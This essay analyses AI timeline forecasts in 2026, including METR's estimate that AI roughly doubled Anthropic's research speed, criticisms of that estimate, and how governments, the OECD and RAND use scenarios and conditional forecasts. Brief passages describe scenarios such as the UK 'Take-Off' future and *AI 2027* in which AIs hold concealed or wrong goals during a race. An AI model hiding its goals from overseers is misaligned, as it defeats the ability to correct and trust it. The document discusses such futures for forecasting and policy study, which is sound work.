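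Readers noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts still differed by about two years, although both thought the milestone was getting close. One reader asked what evidence would make them agree, and an author admitted that the gap was causing "angst". Another reader preferred that forecasters keep their separate estimates. That seems right for research, since an agreed date would have hidden how much the forecast depended on who made it.

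### METR's report on Anthropic

The November revision followed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had spent about eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, explain that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts access to their models and free use of them.

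According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the growth rate had risen by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

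Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. A rough check agrees. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, the factor is 2⁰·⁸, or about 1.74. Replacing the 2 with METR's lower figure of 1.3 would give 1.23, and replacing it with METR's upper figure of 3 would give 2.4.

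In *AI 2027*, progress speeds up this much only five months later, around April 2027. The forecasters now all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They defined such a researcher roughly as an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027.

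### Good for the story, bad for the model

If METR's figure is right, the scenario's central mechanism is running ahead of schedule. In February, a related measure was further behind schedule than any other. AI advanced quickly in between, but the size of the reversal also shows how little anyone knew about uplift when it was first scored.

The team's forecasting model did much worse. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had assigned a probability below 4% to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. If that speed-up has happened, the model's logarithmic score is at least 3.2, nearly as bad as the superforecasters' score for their Mathematical Olympiad forecast. The team looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

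They nevertheless used the model again, keeping only the simulations in which the speed-up was about 1.7 in November 2026. In those simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of about 1.2 in May gave a later date. This procedure treats an uncertain estimate as fact and relies on a small and unusual fraction of the simulations. When something seems to have happened that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model's structure may be wrong, in which case the remaining simulations are wrong too.

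A forecaster who had trusted the model should have moved less far. Suppose that METR was ten times as likely to report what it did if the true speed-up was 1.7 or more than if it was smaller. A starting probability of 4% then rises to

(0.04 × 10) / (0.04 × 10 + 0.96) ≈ 0.29, or 29%.

Someone who started at 30% for other reasons would end at 81%, and there were such reasons. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks earlier Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. He thinks people who were shocked by the METR report should have changed their minds months before.

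Besides using the filtered model, the authors extended recent trends in several simpler ways, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. But these methods drew heavily on Anthropic's own figures for automation, productivity and benchmark scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Mowshowitz later put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worried in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

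### Reasons to expect something slower

Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely accepted METR's findings, made the most detailed criticism in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. One objection is that METR had played down faster growth in the computing power used for training but had not ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power. In one published model, doubling the usual growth in computing power for experiments would by itself speed up progress by a factor of 1.24.

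Tadepalli also distrusts what employees say about their own productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic employees had reported speed-ups as high as 12 times. Tadepalli calculates that even a 7-times speed-up would mean the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than lose its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to avoid going back to GPT-5.2. This implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times in their work and 1.10 to 1.12 times in overall progress.

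The OpenAI answers understate AI's total effect because they compare the latest AI with a slightly older one rather than with no AI. Even so, the two objections are strong together. Multiplying 1.24 by 1.12 gives about 1.4, which is what METR found when it included models from every developer. On these figures, experiments would explain more of the acceleration than AI would.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two questions that the November forecast treats as one: how soon AI will automate AI research, and whether progress will then keep accelerating. Davidson thinks the METR report is strong evidence that automation will come early but weaker evidence of continued acceleration, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still cap progress at several times today's pace. Tadepalli adds that the report has no bearing on whether an AI that excels at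 AI research would soon excel at everything else, which could require data from many other fields.

Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose own results on automating research look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. Its public models were far behind both rivals' six months earlier and have since roughly caught up, which would be surprising if AI uplift decided the race. This evidence is limited because Tadepalli accepts that Google's unreleased models, which it can use for research, are probably still behind. Anthropic and Google may also differ, in which case a forecast for the whole industry should not rest on one company.

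### Hidden evidence and a call for a pause

Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence for the November forecast, whereas titotal could find faults in the team's 2025 model because its code was public. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping its competitors. METR also said that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Even Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the full report when she argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

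Redaction can also change the impression a true statement leaves. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but wrote in the private version of the same document that the speedup was plausibly more than twofold. METR had access to both versions, which is a good argument for letting outside evaluators in. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought the company might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

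METR is not on Anthropic's payroll, but it is close to the people who used its findings. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that METR and the AI Futures Project have offices on neighbouring floors of a Berkeley building. Groups this close can share assumptions and overlook the same mistakes. But Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so its expectations do not seem to explain its findings.

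The November post also called for companies to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI, ideally followed by an international agreement. This gives the authors a reason to want alarming results. In 2025, however, they published later dates when earlier ones would have suited their cause better, which is some evidence against bias. They released the November forecast quickly and warned that it might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Readers have little reason to rely on that assurance, because a coding mistake that shifted an earlier forecast by nine months went unnoticed until December 2025.

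A successful call for a pause would also make the forecast impossible to score. In August the authors had decided that all their dates would assume development as fast as technically feasible. They had not been clear about this before, and some had been assuming the opposite. The change avoids the reflexivity problem that Gordon and Helmer described, because the forecast no longer depends on how people react to it. It also makes the forecast more like a projection, so a missed date cannot refute it if someone has slowed development.

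If nobody slows down and AI still falls short of top experts at the end of 2027, a forecaster who gave it a 35% chance of matching them by then will get a Brier score of 0.12, and one who gave it 65% will get 0.42. A partial slowdown is the most likely source of dispute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, already urged the industry in September to improve its models more slowly. The authors could prevent much of the dispute by saying now how long a delay, and at how many companies, would void the forecast.

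## How governments and policy researchers use AI scenarios, 2023–2026

The AI Futures Project attached dates and probabilities to its November 2026 forecast, which gave critics specific claims to dispute. Government scenario writers usually give officials sets of exploratory scenarios without probabilities. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an essay on AI strategy, gives a common reason for this approach. It argues that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods produce reliable predictions, so planners should compare strategies across several plausible futures.

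### Five futures for British officials

The UK Government Office for Science wrote its first AI scenarios quickly, for Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It consulted more than 70 experts and chose five uncertainties: how capable AI would become, who would have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and whether countries would cooperate. Combining two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty gave 32 possible scenarios. The office discarded the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

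The five scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) deliberately include no largely favourable future. Most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action, which the scenarios leave out. A reader who treats the scenarios as a sample of what might happen will therefore be too pessimistic. When the Office updated the set in June 2026, it added a more hopeful scenario, "Augmented Growth", to balance the risks and opportunities.

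The office wants the new set of scenarios to be a shared baseline for planning across government. This format suits civil servants because a department can use it without first persuading a minister that any particular forecast is right. The office reports regular demand for the 2023 set, but demand does not show that policies improved. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on automating scenario planning, describes the evidence as mixed on whether such exercises counter planners' biases.

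Workshops are also hard to repeat whenever conditions change. The office dated its first report January 2024, published it in April 2025 and replaced it 14 months later. According to the office, leading AIs in March 2024 succeeded half the time at software tasks that take a person about 4 minutes, and by February 2026 they succeeded half the time at tasks that take 12 hours, 180 times as long.

Even when scenarios have no probabilities attached, events can show that their range was too narrow. Two of the office's five scenarios sit at the lowest level of its new capability scale for 2030, where AI supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". Three months after publication, OpenAI released its AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem. The office could answer that it expected AI to excel wherever computers can check the work, as they can in mathematics. But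 if AI soon starts making comparable discoveries in fields where the work is harder to check, the two slow scenarios will have failed years before 2030.

### A working paper becomes a common reference

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, produced a similar set of scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. AI can do well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days if progress slows, and many professional tasks that take a month if it continues. The team concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of the four.

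It assigned no probabilities to its four scenarios. The nine experts interviewed for it expected levels of performance in 2030 that matched the two middle scenarios, though all thought a wide range was plausible. A reader who sees only the four headings could easily give each scenario a 25% chance, a mistake Stephen Schneider warned about with climate scenarios in 2001.

The fastest scenario uses the accelerating rule from the *AI 2027* timelines model, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. Suppose that AIs could do two-hour tasks in October 2025, when the OECD team stopped collecting evidence, and that the first doubling took seven months. All the doublings together then fit within

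7 / 0.1 = 70 months,

so the time horizon becomes infinite in August 2031. By mid-2030 it has already reached about 65 years of work, compared with about three and a half months if every doubling takes seven months. For most kinds of task, the OECD paper gives the result only as "more than a month", which conceals how extreme the assumption becomes.

The *AI 2027* team had to defend this curve because it supported their best guess. The OECD team could include it as one of four plausible futures, which is a weaker claim and needs less evidence. But an official who plans for the fastest scenario still relies on the same rule and should know what it implies.

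The OECD paper carries a notice that it should not be reported as the organisation's official view. Its four scenarios nevertheless reappear in a more prominent publication, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to a summary by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led the writing, and more than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser.

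Both documents describe the same four futures, but they should count as little more than one piece of evidence. Bengio, who chaired the safety report, was one of the nine experts the OECD team interviewed, and the team also thanks Clare and Prunkl for their input. There is nothing improper about this. The safety report's claims are also more modest than its list of backers might suggest. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* notes that the safety report makes no specific policy recommendations.

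### Officials and *AI 2027*

JD Vance, the US vice president, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. This is the clearest case of a senior official reading the scenario. It shows that the scenario reached the top of the American government within weeks of its publication, but not that it changed any policy.

In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, a team member wrote that the team's first priority was being correct and its second was explaining its ideas clearly to a wide audience. Reaching powerful groups was "maybe third", although the team did talk to people in government. A reader objected that being right would not be enough, because some people who predicted the 2008 financial crash were briefly famous, then lost their audience when others decided they were cranks. The team member replied that eminent scientists such as Hinton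 and Bengio were already warning of the risks, and that seeking prestige was not the team's strength.

A correct prediction can look like luck unless people already trust the method behind it. Commentators disagreed about who should vouch for *AI 2027*. The economist Tyler Cowen thought the team should have submitted it to a journal, while Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the public criticism was the peer review. Public critics found errors that the team's own reviewers had missed, but a busy official cannot easily tell which of hundreds of comments are sound.

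Ideas like those in *AI 2027* have also entered policy work as one possibility among several. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, sought informal feedback from the *AI 2027* team and others while writing its own scenarios. The centre's *The future of AI* describes five futures, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. The British office's "Take-Off" scenario has AIs with concealed goals, a close race with China and companies that neglect safety, all of which appear in *AI 2027*. The office may not have borrowed the plot, since others had described such a future earlier. Its inclusion shows that civil servants can circulate, as one of five scenarios, a story they would probably not endorse as a forecast.

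In the tabletop exercise *Intelligence Rising*, players act as AI companies and governments and decide how to develop and regulate AI as events unfold. In 2024 its facilitators drew lessons from 43 games played over four years, including how destabilising races between developers can be. Such games can show officials which decisions they have not prepared for, but they are poor evidence of how often real races would happen, because the designers choose what players know and what counts as winning. To use the exercise for forecasting, researchers would need to compare players' choices with those of real governments.

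### RAND's review of the forecasters

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 RAND review by Gopal Sarma and three colleagues, calls the field's infrastructure immature. Nobody can score forecasts of AGI before it arrives, and small teams build the influential models, which few outsiders try to reproduce.

Tests that track AI progress also become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the experts' 90%. Most leading models then scored in the high 80s, so the test could barely distinguish them. Companies can also influence the tests. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only when OpenAI announced a new model's score.

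The review sensibly rates trends in computing power and investment as robust signals and specific AGI dates as weak ones. It also treats the shift towards earlier dates as a strong signal, because expert surveys, prediction markets and computing models all moved the same way. But the people behind these forecasts read the same news and often one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

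RAND disclosed that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text. The human researchers supplied outlines, checked facts and made the substantive decisions. They found citations to nonexistent papers, misattributed quotations and overconfident claims. Each coauthor then checked every reference.

The review still quotes Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken finding that experts' AI predictions looked like those of non-experts. It also overstates how far Kokotajlo moved his forecast, citing a post written to correct that kind of misunderstanding. Human authors make such mistakes too, and neither error affects the review's main conclusions. But checking that a source contains a claim does not show whether anyone has since corrected it.

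### Contingencies and triggers

RAND's review advises governments to treat AGI forecasts as military planners treat a war over Taiwan, which they prepare for because it is plausible and would matter enormously, without first agreeing on its probability. This approach can persuade officials who distrust every predicted date for AGI, and a first plan costs little. But the approach gives them no way to decide how much to spend. Sarma and colleagues recognise that people could defend almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe, so they favour investments that would be useful on any timeline, such as technical staff who can evaluate AI systems.

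They also base different policies on different kinds of evidence. Security measures should be based on what AI can do in the laboratory, because it would be too late to act once a dangerous system is on sale. Retraining and unemployment support can begin in response to actual job losses, provided governments set up the programmes beforehand.

The review recommends stating in advance what would make planners reconsider. One of its examples is an AI that can complete a several-week software project without help, but this trigger needs a success rate. On the simplified curve used earlier for METR's tests, an AI's time horizon at 50% success is four times its horizon at 80%, a difference of two doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, a trigger set at 50% would be met eight months before one set at 80%. If it doubles every seven months, the gap would be 14 months.

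Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that trigger an automatic response. AI has already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They conclude that the right response depends too much on circumstances to fix in advance. This is a fair objection to automatic laws, but a trigger that obliges nobody to act is easy to ignore. A reasonable compromise would be to name an official who must review the plan, a deadline for the review, and an outside body to decide whether AI has reached the trigger point. Anthropic's experience suggests why an outside body matters, since METR thought the company might have crossed a warning threshold that Anthropic did not think it had crossed.

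### How six weeks became two or three days

RAND's review recommends conditional forecasts, which estimate how an outcome would change under different policies, because a minister cannot judge from a 20% chance of disaster alone whether a particular law would reduce it. That judgment requires two estimates, one with the law and one without it.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

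A six-week delay at Anthropic can postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Suppose that, because smaller-scale research continues during the delay, Anthropic loses only a fifth of six weeks' progress, or about eight days. The world gets dangerous capabilities when the first company reaches them, so the effect of the delay depends on how far ahead of or behind other companies Anthropic would otherwise have been.

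| Anthropic's position without the delay | Postponement for the world |
|---|---|
| 30 days ahead of its nearest rival | 8 days |
| 3 days ahead | 3 days |
| Behind | 0 days |

If the three cases are equally likely, the median postponement is three days. If every leading company lost eight days, the postponement would be eight days in all three cases. The example also suggests why a joint slowdown would achieve more than a delay by one company.

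A forecaster can be very unsure when dangerous AI capabilities will arrive and still be fairly sure that a given delay would move the date by only two or three days. Forecasts of AGI range over decades, but most of that uncertainty affects the dates with and without the delay in the same way. If AI research turns out to be harder than expected, both dates will be later, and the difference between them may hardly change.

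The weakness is that nobody will ever see both outcomes, with the delay and without it. If dangerous capabilities arrive in June 2028 after a delay, no one can observe when they would have arrived otherwise, so no Brier score can show whether a forecast of the delay's effect was right. Forecasters should still publish a forecast for each case, because the one for the case that happens can be scored. Medical researchers solve this problem by comparing many patients who receive a treatment with many who do not, but there is only one AI industry to observe.

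The number of days is also an incomplete measure of what Anthropic did. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment. If engineers use six weeks to fix a serious security flaw, the benefit could be large even if the frontier hardly slows. A conditional forecast covers only the outcome it was designed to estimate, so officials should decide which outcome they care about before requesting a forecast.

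### Forecasts that people try to make true

Conditional forecasts can include the effect of a policy, but publishing any forecast may change what people do. Moore's law is the classic example of a forecast that helped make itself true. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he later revised the doubling time to two years. By the 1990s, the American semiconductor industry was using his law as the baseline for its official roadmaps. RAND's review quotes Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every chipmaker knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace with the law.

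Companies coordinated their investment around Moore's law, which helped keep it true. If everyone had expected transistor counts to double every three years instead, manufacturers might have spent less and met that slower schedule, so either forecast could have proved accurate. The long success of Moore's law is therefore weak evidence that anyone can foresee technology independently of the industry's plans. Its success also required that smaller components be physically possible. Experts were confident that fusion power would arrive by 1986, but their confidence was not enough to deliver it.

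A forecast of dangerous AI could lead people to prevent the danger, as Gordon and Helmer's formula assumed, but a warning about a race can instead persuade each side to go faster. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. In *AI 2027*, the same fear drives the characters towards disaster. Vance's answer shows that a reader can accept the danger of a race and still see it as a reason to continue. It does not show that the scenario influenced him, since he may well have held this view before reading it.

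Authors cannot remove this problem, but they should state in a sentence whether their forecast assumes that governments and companies will respond to the warning. This reduces confusion when the forecast comes due and stops authors from claiming success whatever happens, by saying either that the danger arrived or that their warning prevented it.

### Writing out how a policy would work

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, also proposes using scenarios to test policies. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a plan for advanced AI to write a plausible story in which the plan makes the world better. The writer repeatedly asks what happens next, and whether each government and company is acting in its own interest. This method tests a single plan, unlike ordinary scenario planning, which explores many futures.

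The team gives the example of "beating China" to AGI. A strategist who writes this out must explain what the United States would do with a one-year lead, and whether China would accept defeat. The team also found a gap in its own plan by writing it out. It wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either had a superhuman coder, but each would need a way to check that the other had stopped, and much of the necessary technology did not exist. The team therefore added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it.

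In another example, the team asks whether making AI companies legally liable for harm would have helped in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain has an AI that speeds up its research fiftyfold but may not be safe, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit would probably not determine what OpenBrain does. But the team chose a story in which the main dangers are a race and an AI with the wrong goals. The team concedes that someone more worried about criminals using AI could write a story in which liability works well.

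One reader argued that governments often act on whim, so plans should not assume they will act in their own interests. An author replied that a plan may depend on a leader behaving irrationally, as long as its supporters explain why the leader would. Another reader wanted every scenario to specify who has the authority to stop a project or enforce an agreement. This requirement would improve the test, because a vague phrase like "the government intervenes" can leave out the hardest step.

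Scenario scrutiny takes little effort, since even a one-page story can reveal a missing step. It should appeal to officials, who already use wargames. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that readers may argue over unimportant details and that writers may become too confident in a future they have imagined vividly. It also warns against relying on a single scenario. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) gives the same warning, because planners tend to anchor on the first estimate they see and adjust it too little. Scenario scrutiny is also lenient, since a skilled writer can make most policies succeed on paper. A tougher version would have an opponent of the policy write a story in which it fails.

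No experiment has shown that policies tested this way turn out better. The best evidence so far is that the method revealed a real gap in its inventors' own plan. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from people who wanted the method to work.

In July 2026 the team published *AI 2040*, the normative scenario in which America and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planners call working back from a chosen future backcasting, and the British office had also recommended it to governments. In *Anticipating futures*, Townend, Baden and colleagues (2025) distinguish listing what must happen from finding out whether anyone can make it happen. They add that a good story helps a plan win support but guarantees nothing, because other people can change or hijack the story once it is public.

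A normative scenario also depends on a forecast of what would happen otherwise. By November 2026, the *AI 2040* team thought AI might well outperform top experts by the end of 2027. If so, governments have much less time to build the tools for checking an agreement than they would under a plan that assumes superintelligence arrives in 2030. The goal could still be worth pursuing, but the team would need to redo the schedule.

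### Who should check the models

RAND's review recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that independent groups reproduce influential AI forecasts, build rival models, look for ways the predictions could fail and compare the predictions with events. These checks have better evidence behind them than the other proposals. Titotal's test of the *AI 2027* model on past dates revealed a symptom of a coding error six months before the model's team found the error. In climate science, checking old projections against later temperatures gave people a good reason to trust the models' physics.

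A single check of a forecast can cost very little, as titotal's did. Regular checks would need paid staff who could finish before the forecast went out of date. These checks would mainly persuade researchers, who can follow the details. Officials would benefit indirectly if a trusted body published a short verdict. But even a well-funded reviewer can check only the data it can see, and AI companies hold the data that would best show how much AI is speeding up research.

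The reviewers have interests too. RAND lists itself, with METR and others, among the organisations that evaluate AI, and says governments and philanthropists should prioritise funding this work. In 1982 the National Academy of Sciences similarly combined expert advice with an argument for funding science. Such advice can still be right, but funders should pay several unconnected groups, including some that doubt AGI is near.

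Outsiders could also test sets of scenarios that have no probabilities attached, by checking whether the method would have covered past events. Abdelwahed and colleagues gave their program data on six countries as they stood in January 2021. Its scenarios put five of the 15 possible pairs of countries at war, including all three pairs that had gone to war by January 2026. Five pairs chosen at random would include all three about 2% of the time. But the researchers wrote the program's rules after the wars had begun, and in a similar test on shipping, the scenarios missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. It would be more convincing to fix the rules now and compare the scenarios with later events.
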